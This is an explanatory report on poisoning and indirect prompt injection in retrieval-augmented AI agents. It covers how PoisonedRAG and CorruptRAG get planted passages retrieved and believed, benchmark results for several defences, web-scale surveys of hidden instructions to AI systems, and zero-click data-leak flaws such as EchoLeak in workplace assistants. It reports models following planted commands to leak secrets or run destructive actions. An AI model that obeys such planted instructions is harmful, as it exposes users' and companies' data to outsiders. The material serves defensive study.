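# Secure retrieval and the detection of suspicious results in retrieval-augmented AI agents

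## What is retrieval in an AI agent, and where can it be tampered with?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using both its training and documents fetched for that question. Researchers at Facebook AI Research introduced it in 2020. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attributes its spread to two limits of a model on its own, which lacks information newer than its training data and may produce plausible but false answers on specialised subjects. Many AI agents now use RAG too. An agent is a language model that works in steps, chooses its own searches and tool calls, and can act on the results, so a retrieved document may lead it to make a payment or delete a file, as well as affect what it writes.

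Retrieval also gives outsiders a way to attack the system. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker can sometimes succeed by changing only what the system reads, without touching the model or the user's prompt.

### One question, from document to answer

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent at its help desk and refunds goods that customers return within 30 days. A customer writes that she bought a lamp six weeks ago and asks whether she can still get a refund. The agent retrieves five passages about refunds: the official policy page, an FAQ entry, a paragraph from the terms of sale, a support worker's note in the internal wiki, and a post from the shop's customer forum. The right answer is no. The shop is invented, but this is an ordinary use of retrieval. OpenAI introduces developers to its search tool with a document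 store named "Support FAQ" and a question about the return policy.

Most of the work happens before the customer writes. The shop's software collects the documents into a corpus and splits them into chunks. Chunk size is a compromise, because a long chunk mixes several subjects and a short one can separate a rule from its exceptions. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide gives a default of 800 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbouring chunks. Nearly every sentence is then in two chunks, so one false sentence can appear twice in the results.

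An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The software writes the embeddings to an index, the searchable form of the corpus. In Amazon Web Services' retrieval service, the index also links each chunk to its original document, according to AWS's *How it works*.

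When the question arrives, the embedding model converts it in the same way, and the software measures how close it lies to the chunks. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question with embedding q and a chunk with embedding d, it is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The denominator multiplies their lengths as vectors, so only their directions affect the result. A value of 1 means the lists point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. With lists of just two numbers, a question at (1, 2) and a chunk at (2, 3) give 8 / (√5 × √13), or about 0.99, while a chunk at (3, 1) gives 5 / (√5 × √10), or about 0.71. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

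An example from OpenAI shows the benefit over keyword search. For the question "When did we go to the moon?", a sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 65% although it shares no words with the question, while a sentence about eating a moon cake shares many words and scores 28%. Some systems combine this kind of score with a keyword score.

A second model, called a reranker, often then reorders the shortlist. It compares the question with each passage more closely, which is more accurate than comparing embeddings but too slow for a whole corpus. The software keeps the k best passages, known as the top-k. In the lamp case k is five, which is also the default maximum in AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases*. The software then places the five passages in the model's context, alongside the shop's instructions and the customer's question, and the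 model uses all of this to write its answer.

### What the ranking measures

Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the retrieval step as a formula:

R(q, D) = Top_k { σ(E(q), E(D_i)) }, for i = 1 to N

Here D is a corpus of N documents, E is the embedding model and σ is the similarity measure. The formula uses only the question and the text of the documents, so a document's score doesn't depend on who wrote it or whether its claims about refunds are true. A forum post that gives customers 90 days is as close to the lamp question as a policy page that gives them 30, and it may be closer if its wording matches the customer's.

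People who evaluate search systems define their target the same way. *Coverage, Not Averages* (2026) instructs assessors to count a document as relevant if it would satisfy the user's information need, and lists confusing a document's quality with its relevance as a common mistake.

A retriever built on a capable language model may still show little preference for true statements over false ones. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) tested twelve public retrievers and rerankers by giving them the opening of a factual passage and four continuations, one true and three with a single detail changed. Guessing would find the true one 25% of the time. The retrievers typically found it 25 to 35% of the time, while the general language models they were built on reached 60 to 70%. These scores are only loosely comparable, because the language models ranked the continuations by probability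 and the retrievers by similarity, but the retrievers' scores are poor even without the comparison.

Wu and colleagues then gave the strongest retriever a thousand candidates instead of four, and its accuracy fell from 33.3% to 26.6%. They take this as a sign that extra candidates confuse it. The figures also suggest that the retriever could usually find the right subject among a thousand texts but could not tell the true version from the altered ones. This is more worrying for security, because a poisoned document, a text that someone has planted or altered to mislead an agent, is very often an altered version of a true one. Wording also mattered a great deal. When a language model rephrased the true continuations so that they resembled the opening less, a retriever and a reranker each chose correctly on only about 30% of the items they had previously got right.

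Web search engines use more than relevance to rank pages. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (Zhong, Cai and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by employees of the Chinese search company Baidu, describes a ranking that adds authority, freshness and quality. None of these establishes that a claim is true. The authority score comes from a fixed rule about the type of website, regardless of the question, and under such a rule a stranger's post on a shop's own forum could get the shop's authority score. Freshness depends on the publication date, so a page planted yesterday would score highly. Quality covers layout and readability.

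These signals were developed for human readers, who could open several results and compare them. Zhong and colleagues note that users of AI search mostly see the finished answer, which makes a bad source harder to spot. In the lamp example, the owner never learns that a forum post was among the five passages.

### Who can write to the sources

Agents draw on three kinds of source, and they differ most in who can write to them.

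A curated corpus is a collection that an organisation maintains for itself. Everyone with editing rights to the wiki or the shared drive can write to it, and so can the software that copies material in from elsewhere, although in principle the organisation's own staff control it. If the shop indexes its forum or support tickets, customers can write to the corpus too.

On the open web anyone can publish, and the agent's operator has no say over what a page contains or when it changes.

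The third source is the agent's own memory, the notes it stores in one session and looks up in another. Outsiders normally cannot access it directly, but the agent fills it from web pages, documents, emails and tool output. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four channels by which such material becomes a stored note. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes more broadly that anything an agent observes can influence what it stores.

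Research on defences usually starts with an assumption about which of these points an attacker can reach. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) assumes that the defender controls everything except the content of documents. In its threat model, the attacker can insert or edit documents in sources it owns or has broken into, can query the system like any user, and knows how the defence works, including its thresholds. An attacker who uses that knowledge to adjust to the defence is called an adaptive attacker. The paper excludes direct tampering with the index and fluent falsehoods from legitimate sources. The second exclusion matters a lot in everyday use, because if the shop's own policy page is out of date, the agent will give the lamp's owner a wrong answer without any attacker being involved.

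### The points of tampering

Xu and colleagues sorted 135 papers on RAG security, all public by the end of April 2026, by the point in the pipeline where an attack first acts. They then matched each attack surface with a layer of defence at the same point. The table applies their scheme to the refund question.

| Point | What tampering looks like | Layer of defence | Attack papers | Defence papers |
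|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Someone plants or edits a passage about refunds | Checks on admission, records of provenance, removal of bad documents | 42 (with index) | 4 (with index) |
| Index | Someone changes the stored chunks or embeddings | Integrity checks on the stored data | counted above | counted above |
| Retriever | Someone alters the query, the ranking or the retriever itself, so that a chosen passage enters the top five | Filtering and cross-checking of the candidates | 5 | 12 |
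| Context | Text in a retrieved passage acts on the model as a command | Isolation of passages, more robust generation | 1 | 21 |

Provenance here means the verified record of where a document came from, who wrote or changed it, and when. The scheme's fourth surface is the theft of private documents through the agent's answers, covered by 16 papers on attacks and 19 on defence. This surface concerns secrecy, since an agent can leak its corpus even if every document in it is genuine.

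The gap in the first row, 42 attack papers against 4 defence papers, needs careful reading because Xu and colleagues count each paper once. They count a planted document that carries a hidden command as an attack on the source, which is why the context row shows a single attack. They count a filter that removes planted documents after the search as a defence of the retriever. Most of the 42 attacks therefore do face some defence at a later stage. Even so, the counts show that researchers have mostly tried to catch poisoned documents after the system has let them in, and have written little about keeping them out. The later filters also have a harder job. Xu and colleagues observe that many of them expect poison to look abnormal, while recent attacks use fluent text that fits the corpus.

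### False facts and hidden instructions

A poisoned document can do harm by serving as misleading evidence or by carrying instructions, and Tran and colleagues distinguish between the two.

Suppose the forum post in the lamp case is poisoned in one of two ways. In the first, the post states that the refund period is 90 days. The model works as intended, answering from the retrieved passages, and promises a refund that the shop does not owe. In the second, called indirect prompt injection, the post contains instructions that the attacker hopes the model will follow. These instructions may have nothing to do with refunds, and the damage can extend to anything the agent's tools can reach, such as customer records or outgoing mail.

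Either version must first reach the top five results, a requirement that the much-studied PoisonedRAG attack addresses directly. The two versions call for different defences. A detector can look for commands to a language model, since they are out of place in a customer forum. A false refund period has the same form as a true one, so detecting it takes outside knowledge, either a better source or a record of who wrote the post. An agent that never followed commands in retrieved text would be safe from the second version but would still wrongly refund the lamp in the first.

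### How researchers measure attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the answer or takes the action the attacker wanted. If someone plants passages against 100 refund questions and the agent promises the false refund on 60 of them, the rate is 60%. The rate depends on the whole system, because a poisoned passage may get past every filter and still fail when the other four retrieved passages contradict it.

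A detector typically gives each document a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Its miss rate is the share of poisoned documents it fails to flag, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean documents it flags. The threshold in use, called the operating point, determines both rates.

Suppose a detector scores nine passages. The four poisoned ones get 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five clean ones get 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1.

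| Threshold | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.55 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.80 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well the scores separate poisoned passages from clean ones, without choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random poisoned passage as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5. The nine passages form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one poisoned and one clean passage. The poisoned passage has the higher score in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.90.

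That figure is the same in all three rows of the table, although the detector in the last row lets through three out of four poisoned passages. An operator has to choose one of these rows. Kumar and Sahaym compare filters, some of which set the threshold from clean documents, for instance at the score that only 1% of them exceed, while others use a threshold fixed in advance.

Even a low false-positive rate can remove passages the agent needs. At five passages a question, a rate of 5% removes a clean passage from about one question in four, and the missing passage could be the policy page. An attack success rate reported alone can mislead because it doesn't account for these losses. A filter that discarded every passage would bring the rate close to zero, but the help desk agent could no longer look up the refund policy.

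## How does a poisoned document change an agent's answer?

To change an answer, a poisoned document must reach the model's context and then lead the model to the answer the attacker wants. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) express this as two conditions in *PoisonedRAG*. Let p be the planted document, a the attacker's answer, M the language model, and R(q, D) the top-k passages for question q from corpus D.

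- Retrieval condition: p ∈ R(q, D ∪ {p}). Once p is in the corpus, it ranks among the top-k for the question.
- Generation condition: M(q, {p}) = a. The model gives the answer a when p is the only passage in its context.

The second condition applies to p on its own. Zou and colleagues reason that a text that leads the model to the wrong answer by itself is more likely to do so alongside other passages, but this is not guaranteed.

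In the refund example, suppose another customer has posted on the shop's forum to ask the same question about a six-week-old lamp, and nobody has replied. The post makes the top five because it is so close to the new question. But it mentions no refund period, so the agent still answers from the policy page and correctly says no. Now suppose that someone writes, in a long forum post about parking, that customers have 90 days to return anything. A model that read only this post would promise the refund. But the post ranks fortieth because it is mostly about parking, so the agent never sees it.

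Zou and colleagues also tested texts that met only one condition. Texts built only to rank highly took up nearly all the retrieved places, but they produced the attacker's answer on just 1 to 6% of questions. Texts optimised only to steer the model produced it on 1 to 2%, because the retriever did not return them. Texts that stated the wrong answer convincingly, with no special effort to make them rank highly, produced it on 57 to 100%, depending on the dataset. A text that answers a question is usually about the same subject, so the retriever often returns it anyway.

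### The PoisonedRAG experiment

The main experiment used three public question-answering datasets: Natural Questions, with 2.7 million Wikipedia passages; HotpotQA, with 5.2 million Wikipedia passages; and MS-MARCO, with 8.8 million web passages. Zou and colleagues picked 100 questions with short factual answers from each dataset, had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each, and planted five passages per question, the same number the system retrieved. The simulated attacker could add text to the corpus but could not read the rest of it or query the language model. In the harder of two settings, the attacker also knew nothing about the retriever.

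Even in that setting, the attack succeeded on 88 to 99% of questions across eight models, and it exceeded 90% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. It still succeeded on 94 to 100% of questions with a larger corpus of 21 million passages from a full copy of Wikipedia. Among 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, a planted passage was retrieved for 0.3% and no answers changed, so an operator who spot-checked ordinary questions would probably have noticed nothing.

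Zou and colleagues first posted the paper in February 2024, and the models they tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the open LLaMA-2 and Vicuna models) are now old. The design also has a problem that newer models would not fix. The researchers planted five passages and the system retrieved five, so poison made up 96% of what the models read on Natural Questions. The headline figure therefore measures how models answer when nearly all their sources agree on a falsehood. When the system retrieved 50 passages, about a tenth of them poisoned, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%, which is still high for so small a share of the context.

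### A single planted document

An attacker may need only one planted passage per question instead of five. *CorruptRAG*, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), uses just one. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested it on a newer model, GPT-5-mini, with 921 Natural Questions items and ten retrieved passages. Korn kept only questions for which a search without the planted text found a passage with the right answer, so the model normally had both true and false evidence.

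Korn also recorded whether the planted passage reached the context, which makes it possible to measure the two conditions separately:

attack success ≈ (share of questions where the passage is retrieved) × (share of those where the model then gives the attacker's answer)

A plainly written false passage reached the top ten results on about 61.5% of questions. When it did, a standard RAG system gave the false answer 49.3% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 30%, close to the 30.7% overall success rate that Korn measured. The CorruptRAG passage reached the context almost every time and produced the false answer on 81.9% of questions. All the success rates here count only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. In three of the four system designs that Korn compared, most of the CorruptRAG passage's advantage over the plain passage came from its effect on the model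 after retrieval rather than from its better ranking.

### What attackers want

In all these experiments the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as a 90-day refund period. Researchers have studied several other aims.

An attacker may want the system to refuse to answer. The help desk agent would then tell the lamp's owner that it doesn't know the refund policy, even though the policy page is in its index. Some refusal attacks take effect only when the question contains a certain word or phrase, such as a product's name. Tran and colleagues also describe untargeted attacks, in which the attacker makes answers to many questions less reliable without seeking a particular reply.

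Other attackers want the agent to give a slanted opinion. *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that shift a system's stance on a whole topic. A shop's competitor, for example, might want an agent to sound doubtful whenever someone asks about a brand of lamp. Such an attack would be hard to catch by checking answers, because there is no reference answer to compare an opinion with.

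Finally, the attacker may want the model to obey a hidden instruction, as in indirect prompt injection.

### What weakened the attacks

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks under the same conditions. Seven aimed to produce a chosen wrong answer, three a refusal, and three a refusal set off by a trigger phrase. The researchers tested them on five question-answering datasets and on ten expanded versions with either five or 30 correct texts added for every attacked question.

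In Zhang and colleagues' tests, PoisonedRAG had a 62% success rate on Natural Questions, compared with 97% in the original paper. They attribute much of the gap to the language models involved, including the one that wrote the poisoned texts. When they replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 as the writer, success rose to 84%. The same attack may therefore get stronger as language models improve.

The extra correct texts made a much bigger difference. PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 62% to 11% with five added texts and to 3% with 30. The stronger version of CorruptRAG fell from 88% to 50% with five and to 20% with 30. For most questions in the original dataset, the system retrieved only one correct passage, so poisoned passages could fill much of the top five. The added texts pushed many poisoned passages out of the top five and contradicted those that remained.

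This suggests that stating important facts in several places that outsiders cannot edit is an easy precaution. The lamp's owner is better protected if the 30-day limit appears on the policy page, in the FAQ and in the terms of sale. However, the benchmark probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers tailored each added text to rank highly for its question, and ordinary company documents would not match so well.

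Zhang and colleagues also tested seven defences. The table shows attack success on the original Natural Questions dataset for two attacks meant to cause a wrong answer and one meant to cause a refusal.

| Defence | What it does | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | Refusal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62% | 88% | 87% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before the search | 62% | 83% | 97% |
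| InstructRAG | Asks the model to judge whether the passages help, and to use its own knowledge if not | 57% | 62% | 0% |
| AstuteRAG | Merges the passages with what the model already knows | 58% | 69% | 1% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately, then combines the answers | 31% | 26% | 11% |
| Perplexity filter | Flags text that reads unnaturally | 60% | 89% | 88% |
| Norm filter | Flags embeddings of unusual length | 61% | 89% | 87% |
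| TrustRAG | Groups similar passages, drops suspicious ones, then draws on the model's knowledge | 5% | 4% | 1% |

The two filters, which look for odd text or odd embeddings, made almost no difference. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG nearly eliminated the refusals but did not prevent most of the false answers. TrustRAG did best against the attacks, but in many settings it answered over 20 percentage points fewer questions correctly than an undefended system that was not under attack. According to the logs, it often threw out all five passages, even when all five were clean. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the defences gives robust protection.

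InstructRAG, AstuteRAG and TrustRAG also rely on the model's own knowledge, which suits questions about well-known public facts. That knowledge would be much less useful to the help desk agent, because a model is unlikely to have learned one shop's refund period in training.

### How agents fared

Zhang and colleagues also ran eight attacks, seven of them adapted from ordinary RAG, on an agent that looks up solved examples in a memory of 10,000 entries. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 25% of questions with GPT-4o and 67% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The stronger version of CorruptRAG succeeded on 51 to 94%, depending on the model. An attack designed for agents succeeded on 4% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 83% with GPT-4o, the lowest and highest rates among the models. The researchers conclude that an agent's added complexity does not hinder poisoning.

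In direct comparisons, poisoned documents misled agents less often than they misled standard RAG systems. Zou and colleagues tested the PoisonedRAG attack on an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching, and it succeeded on 52 to 72% of questions, compared with 91 to 99% for standard RAG with their default model on the same datasets. In Korn's experiment, a single CorruptRAG passage succeeded on 43.8% of questions when an agent could run further searches, about half the rate for standard RAG with the same model. The plain false passage, once retrieved, misled the agent only 14.9% of the time. Being able to look for a second source seems to make these attacks less successful, but it does not reliably prevent them.

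Two other designs in the benchmark also resisted the attack better than ordinary RAG. One searches only when the model is unsure of its answer, which cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 62% to 11%. Again, the help desk would gain little, because its agent has to look up the refund policy. The other design answers questions over a conversation of several turns, and the attack's success rate there was 44%. The system rewrites each follow-up question using the earlier conversation, and the rewritten question often no longer matches the one the attacker prepared for.

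### What raises or lowers the risk

*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested all 432 combinations of a set of common design choices, then used regression to estimate the effect of each choice with the others held constant.

In tests by Pereira and colleagues, the choice of language model affected attack success most, with a rate about 17 percentage points higher for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b than for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. gpt-oss-120b also declined to answer less often, so some of its extra errors may come from answering when the evidence was doubtful. The retriever had the second-largest effect. Compared with keyword search, embedding search lowered attack success by about 7 points, and a retriever that follows links between related documents lowered it by about 14. Adding a second copy of the database lowered it by about 4 points, while poisoning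 both copies raised it by about 6. Chunk size and overlap had little effect within the narrow ranges tested. The study used only 100 matched pairs of questions, two models and one kind of attack, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their exact size.

Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance that a planted passage reached the context by about 9 percentage points. It often raised attack success too, especially with keyword search. In the PoisonedRAG experiment, retrieving more passages reduced attack success because planted passages already filled the top five, so a longer list could only add clean text. A planted passage that ranks fourth, by contrast, reaches the context only if the list is long enough to include it. Retrieving more passages helps when it adds passages with the right answer, but Zhang and colleagues report that longer lists gave little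 protection on the original Natural Questions, where the extra passages were mostly irrelevant.

The poisoned share of the context also matters, but no single share is safe in every setting. The defence paper *TriShieldRAG* (2026) derived a boundary of 50% by assuming that poison must outnumber clean passages, but measured boundaries of 21% on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO. In its tests, one poisoned passage among five succeeded 13% of the time, far below the 82% in Korn's experiment with one in ten. The two experiments used different attacks and models, and these can evidently matter more than the share.

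A reranker can also reduce the risk. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a reranker trained only on clean documents cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8%, although the attack was not designed for systems with a reranker.

Newer models can still be vulnerable to poisoned documents. Zhang and colleagues found all ten of their models vulnerable, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet the most resistant. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), which tested five models, attack success rates ranged from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 60%. The test used only 15 scenarios, so the gap between GPT-5.3 and Claude was two scenarios. Ordinary accuracy tests are a poor guide to which model best resists poisoning. The five models in *RAGStress* (2026) all scored close to the maximum with clean documents, but their scores differed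 widely when the documents contained false facts and contradictions.

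## How common is manipulated content outside the laboratory?

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the poisoned documents themselves. The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns public web pages that contain instructions to AI systems, because anyone can download those pages and search them for suspicious wording. Evidence about private mailboxes and company files comes mainly from security researchers who have found weaknesses in particular products.

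### Searching the public web

Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Their main source was an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplemented by Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They searched for known wordings of injected instructions and, after validating the matches, found 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts, or roughly one page in 100,000. This is a lower bound because they designed the search to avoid false alarms rather than to find every instance.

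Validation is essential because most text that looks like an injection is harmless. In *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026, Google reported that a simple search mostly returned research papers, teaching material and security articles that quote injections as examples. Google therefore filtered in three steps. It first searched Common Crawl's monthly snapshots, each of two to three billion pages, for popular injection phrases. It then used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match and whether the text fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results. A company that screened its own documents by phrase alone would have the same problem, and would probably flag its security team's training slides.

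Many of the instances that Khodayari and colleagues found are near-copies of one another. After they merged texts that differed by only a few words, 363 templates remained, and 54 of those accounted for 95% of instances. The Internet Archive held copies of some of the pages from a year earlier, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection.

About 87% of the instances were invisible to a human visitor. Most of these were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's code or the headers that a server sends with a page. Others were in the page itself, but in tiny type, in the same colour as the background or underneath something else. Software that extracts a page's text for retrieval normally discards headers and comments, but it usually keeps white text on a white background, and the model then reads it like any other sentence.

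### What the authors wanted

Khodayari and colleagues grouped the texts by meaning to work out the purpose of each one. Two researchers labelled the groups independently and settled disagreements by discussion. A text could have more than one purpose.

| Purpose | What the text asks an AI system to do | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Mostly to produce nonsense or endless output, occasionally to run a destructive command | 8,894 | 1,864 |
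| Protecting content | Not to copy, reuse or train on the page | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing bots | To give itself away, for example by including a certain word in a form | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | To drop its current task | 2,632 | 121 |
| Reputation | To praise, cite or recommend a product, page or job applicant | 1,521 | 139 |
| Data theft | To reveal its developer's instructions or secrets such as access keys | 13 | 10 |

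Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but much of it probably comes from site owners who want to interfere with programs that copy their pages. The host counts imply that at least 1,600 of the 2,042 hosts carried both disruptive and protective texts. Also, 78% of all instances were in the site's own content, and only about 1% came from user interactions such as comments.

About a tenth of the texts concern data theft or reputation, and these most resemble an attack on a user. An attack on the help desk agent from the refund example would be unusual but could be serious. Customer-support agents were the main targets of the attempts at data theft and of the 157 texts containing destructive commands, and they often have access to customer records or payment systems.

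Google found similar categories: harmless pranks, guidance on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away. It labelled only data theft and the destruction of files on the user's machine as malicious. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Google did not publish the counts behind that percentage, but figures from Khodayari and colleagues give a rough idea of the scale. Their two closest categories, data theft and destructive commands, had 170 instances together. A 32% rise would add about 54 instances across a web of billions of pages.

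Google also judged the malicious cases to be unsophisticated. Most appeared to come from individual site authors running experiments or playing pranks, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more for an attacker who controls them and because attackers are using AI to automate their work.

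Some later reports describe people with clearer criminal aims. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for this kind of attack.

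### How often models obeyed

A planted instruction works only if a model reads it and obeys. Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models obey, using 100 different injections from their collection, each on its original page. They asked 13 models, from a very small Qwen model to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers checked each output by hand.

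The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate depended heavily on the form of the page.

| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
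| The raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to clues in the HTML that a sentence is hidden, such as comment tags or a style that makes it invisible. Plain text lacks these clues, so the planted sentence looks like part of the article.

The low figures for HTML and raw responses are partly misleading because these versions were often too long to process, especially for the small models, which were also the most easily misled. The snapshot is a fairer comparison because it caused few failures. Its rate was still less than a third of the plain-text rate, which suggests that keeping some of the page's structure helps. Systems that retrieve web pages often discard this structure by reducing each page to plain text before splitting it into chunks.

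The three small models followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text, while the averages for the larger groups of models were between 2.4% and 3.4%. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and one from ByteDance, were the most likely to point out an injection, but they did so in only 25% of runs. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

These rates are far below the success rates in the PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG experiments, where the researchers wrote each text to produce a believable wrong answer to a particular question. Most of the texts on the web are crude, fixed commands unrelated to what the user asked. The test is therefore weak evidence of how models would handle a skilled attacker. It also involved only summaries, so it doesn't show whether an agent with tools would have acted on the instructions.

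### Weaknesses in workplace assistants

Assistants that search a company's mail and files are a more valuable target because they can read confidential material and outsiders can often send them something to read. Security researchers have demonstrated several serious weaknesses in these products.

The best known case is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, documents and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that an outsider could make Copilot leak data by sending an employee an email. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but Copilot did have to retrieve it while answering a question. The leak could include anything in the model's context at the time, such as earlier conversation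 and the internal documents Copilot had fetched. *CVE-2025-32711* (INCIBE, 2025), an entry in the public register of software flaws, gives EchoLeak a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw, which it did by updating Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May, before Aim made the flaw public in June. Microsoft said no customers had been affected. Outsiders cannot easily check this, and victims might not have noticed an attack, because Copilot could be made to hide where the instructions had come from.

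Google had a similar problem with Gemini Enterprise, its assistant for searching company data. The security company Noma reported the weakness, which it called GeminiJack, to Google in 2025 and published it that December. An outsider could plant instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email, and an employee's ordinary search would then leak company data. Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* quotes Noma as saying that no traditional security tools were triggered. Noma demonstrated that the attack was possible, but this is not evidence that anyone had carried it out.

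According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, Google fixed the flaw by changing how Gemini Enterprise and a related product, Vertex AI Search, work with their retrieval and indexing systems, and by separating the two products completely.

In December 2026, the team that discovered EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, described three more weaknesses in Copilot. According to Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, attackers could use emails to steal data through these weaknesses without a click from the victim. Microsoft fixed one in September and the other two in November, and Cato knows of no exploitation, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). One of Copilot's documented protections, a block on outgoing traffic from the isolated environment where it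 runs code, had failed. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

That verdict comes from a company that sells protection for AI systems, but events support it. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, and about a year later the same team got data out of the same product by other routes. Copilot still has to read messages from strangers alongside confidential files, so fixing one route leaves others to be found. Google's security staff take a similar view of their own products. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve this kind of problem and move on.

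So far, the public record contains many crude attempts on the open web and a few powerful attacks that specialists developed to report them. Aim's researchers needed about three months to work out how to attack Copilot. None of the accounts of EchoLeak or ReLeak names a victim, but this is weak evidence that no company has been attacked this way, since a company that discovered such an attack might well keep it quiet.

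### What the searches miss

The two searches of the web could not cover company wikis, support tickets or employees' mailboxes, or count attempts to plant text in an assistant's memory. Common Crawl also skips pages that require a login, which rules out most social media. Google has seen injections on social media and plans a separate study. A website can also show planted text only to visitors it recognises as AI agents, in which case an archive would store the page without that text.

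Khodayari and colleagues searched for known injection wordings, which also shaped their results. They report that 99% of their instances contain a command for the model to abandon its current task, and they suggest that defenders look for such commands first. These commands are also the best-known type of injection, so the search was likely to find them. It could easily have missed subtler text, text in another language or text inside an image. The researchers acknowledge these gaps and say that how much they missed is unknown.

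False facts are even harder to count. No list of suspicious phrases would catch the forum post that promises a 90-day refund period. Even a researcher who knew the shop's real policy could not count the post as an attack without knowing why it was written. Customers misremember refund periods, and old pages go out of date. Ordinary search results contain many unreliable pages that nobody wrote with AI in mind.

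The rates in these web studies therefore do not measure how often people plant false facts for AI systems to find. This is a serious gap, because plainly written falsehoods often succeeded in Korn's tests.

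## What can be checked before a document enters the index?

A company decides which documents its agent can search, even though nobody can stop strangers from publishing false refund periods. Researchers have written little about this stage, as Xu and colleagues' counts showed. One reason may be that many useful controls come from ordinary document management and predate RAG.

### Who can write to the corpus

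The simplest control is to limit who can add or edit documents. The shop could let only two people edit the refund policy and leave the customer forum out of the index. The agent would then miss any customer's post that explains how to fit a bulb no official page mentions. The shop could instead keep the forum in a separate index that the agent doesn't search for questions about refunds.

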